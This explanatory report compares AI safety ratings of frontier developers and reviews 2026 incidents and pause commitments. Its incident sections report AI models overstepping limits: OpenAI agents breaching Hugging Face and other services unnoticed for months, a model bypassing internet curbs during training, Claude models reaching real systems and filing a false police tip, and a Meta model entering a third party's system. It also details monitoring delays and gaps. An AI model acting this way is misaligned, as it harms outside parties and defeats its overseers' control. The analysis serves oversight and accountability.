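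The summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from safety benchmark scores to whistleblowing policies. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and answers to a survey, which five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

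| Company | Framework study, overall | Framework study, governance | AI Safety Index score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2.28 (C in the index's table, C+ in its text) |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Not rated |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not rated |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Not rated |
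| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | Not rated |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | Not rated |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | Not rated |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Not rated |
| Z.ai | Not rated | Not rated | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | 0.87 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | Not rated | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 (F) |

The index's reviewers credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework. They marked Google DeepMind down for unclear decision-making authority and the lack of any audit, and xAI for "gaping holes" in its tests. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework. Companies scored worst on existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, where the highest grade was a D+.

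The two ratings agree on the leaders, but they are not independent. The index took its framework indicators, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the twelve-framework study. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this involvement, which is probably a reason to give G42's rank less weight.

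Both ratings mostly score what companies publish, so a careless company with a good document scores better than a careful one with a thin document until someone notices the carelessness. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The ratings also measure whether a process exists more than how good it is, so a company can score well for a danger threshold that it has set far too high.

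The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, weeks before the incidents that would have tested its grades. Its reviewers noted that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after "some period of broad internal use", which left that period largely unassessed. Later events supported this criticism, since most of the problems that followed happened inside companies, before release. The two top-rated developers both had to disclose incidents, but this does not mean that the ranking should be reversed, because a low-rated company may not have noticed its own incidents or may have kept quiet about them.

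### OpenAI's August pause

In the 2026 incidents, models that companies were training or testing exceeded their limits and reached outside systems without permission.

In OpenAI's most serious case, in July, its models got into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, and the company discovered this only days later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had been working together for months without employees noticing. OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close tabs on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

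OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than live monitoring, since the engineers already knew what had happened. Even if a live alert had come several hours later, staff would still have had about a day to act before the breach.

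On August 6, OpenAI staff concluded that they could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

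OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause on August 18. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued during the pause. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any development in response to safety concerns. OpenAI also aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a serious problem. Staff were to pause the work if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

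The Preparedness Framework deserves some credit, because a threshold written in 2025 triggered action before Astra went on sale. It is harder to judge how closely OpenAI followed the framework's rule on halting development. The company continued the Astra work that met its new security rules and stopped the rest. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, the first to do so, and the company released it that month with stronger safeguards. That may have been a reasonable reading of the framework, but only people who worked for OpenAI ruled on it.

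### The September incident

On September 20, another OpenAI model got limited access to the internet during training. This time the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

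OpenAI missed August's 30-minute rule by roughly two hours. It had cut the time it took to notice a problem from days to minutes, but lost much of the benefit because nobody stopped the problem even though the reviewer could see it. Control Room, the central stop switch that OpenAI described in November, directly addresses that weakness.

OpenAI published an account within a week. It abandoned the run and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. The run's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held, which is a fair reason to write assumptions down. OpenAI also added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access.

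Before training resumed, OpenAI used its own models to look for other ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had chosen to keep these connections after the July attack for jobs such as logging and authentication. The first round of repairs had therefore left more gaps than the one the September model found, which helps to explain the ban on live internet access during frontier training.

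In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they can access unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and the engineers responsible. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, an area that the September failure suggests needs checking. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its findings. OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord it had signed at the White House, and California sued the company in the same week, so the agreements are weak evidence of what it would do without outside pressure.

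The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that internal checks can work, because staff found the faults before any customer did. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling it. Mowshowitz points out that the previous version was less than a month old, and Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI's response to a failed test on a model it badly needed would be stronger evidence of its resolve.

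### Anthropic, Meta and the Philadelphia police

Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

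These disclosures are in tension with Anthropic's position in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three weeks later, Anthropic called its own models' behaviour misaligned. It published the cases itself, but The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened.

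Anthropic's longest documented delay in detecting and reporting an incident involved a small harm. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

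The tip would almost certainly fall outside the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, so no legal deadline applied. The people affected therefore depend on how quickly the company checks its own records. A more convincing fake tip could have wasted detectives' time for weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

A model Meta was developing got into a third party's system because an independent testing firm had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story reposted by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu. Outside evaluators are usually counted as a safeguard, but they also create risk when they test a powerful model in a badly built environment. Developers therefore have to check their evaluators' security before handing over a model.

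Most of these incidents combined technical and organisational failures:

| Incident | Technical failure | Organisational failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The test environment did not contain the models | The company closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest |
| OpenAI, September | Network controls had a gap, and the automatic stop did not work | Staff were unsure whether to stop the run |
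| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | The models discounted signs that the systems were real | The tests went ahead with an internet connection that nobody had intended |
| The false police tip | The model took an action that nobody had authorised | Two months passed before the company detected and reported it |
| Meta | The test environment was misconfigured | Neither Meta nor the testing firm caught the mistake in time |

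Technical faults allowed the incidents to start, while organisational faults did much to determine how long they lasted. The technical faults will be hard to fix, since no developer can yet guarantee how a capable model will behave or build an environment that it certainly cannot leave. The organisational faults are ordinary management problems, such as incomplete monitoring and unclear authority to stop work, which other industries have long experience of handling.

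### Promises to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy committed it to pause the training of more capable models if the required safeguards were not ready. But Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had already built the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards. The February version weakened the commitment much further by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Index reviewers describe the result as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

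Anthropic's defence is a collective-action argument. If five companies were racing and the most careful one stopped for a year, the other four would continue, so the world would still get the dangerous model, perhaps a few months later and from a company with weaker safeguards. The careful company would also lose its best researchers and its influence over the rules. On this view, only a pause that binds every leading developer would reduce the risk, so it would be useless for one company to promise to stop alone.

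Critics answer that such a condition stops working once every company adopts it, because each can point to the others and none has to stop first. One index reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also backed away from their pause commitments. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that a company which measures its risk against its competitors' can let its standards fall along with theirs.

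The collective-action argument against pausing is strong for long pauses but much weaker for short ones. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone, and was still releasing leading models in November. Anthropic has also delayed new pretraining by six weeks. A pause of a few weeks to fix a known fault is minor compared with the accident it might prevent, and it makes sense whatever competitors do. Anthropic could have kept a firm promise to pause in such cases and made only longer pauses conditional. Regulators and customers would then also have known in advance what would make the company stop.

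Companies are now looking for a way to pause together. Amodei proposed a deliberate slowdown of frontier development, and the Indian Express reports that Altman and Elon Musk signalled support while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resisted. The Future of Life Institute found that earlier offers to pause required companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, but none defined what would start or end the pause. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. If those three agreed on thresholds, they would have much less excuse for making their promises conditional.

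In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

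Although OpenAI has since added safety cases and stage reviews, it does not appear to have published a replacement for that clause. The clause lets OpenAI loosen its rules, but in 2026 it tightened them while competitors continued. The next version of the framework will show whether OpenAI still wants that option.

xAI's change is harder to defend. Its draft framework contained specific danger thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework of August 2025 left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues recommend change logs with reasons, because outsiders otherwise cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or has simply lowered the bar.

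### Companies that report their own breaches

In October 2024, a year after adopting its scaling policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. It admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that the models might have performed slightly better on some tests if staff had used standard prompting techniques. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. The testing problem matters more than the delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

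Anthropic's three-day delay counted as a missed deadline only because the company had set a date. Stelling and colleagues gave its 2025 framework 100% for specifying how often it would test, in terms of both time and computing power. Seven of the other frameworks scored 10% or less on this measure. A company that promises to test its models "regularly" has no specific deadline to miss, so a clean record may only reflect a vague promise.

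Anthropic admitted the lapse voluntarily and faced few consequences. A similar lapse under a legal framework could now bring a fine in California, so companies have less reason to disclose one themselves. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of its procedures, which should find a late test even if the company does not disclose it.
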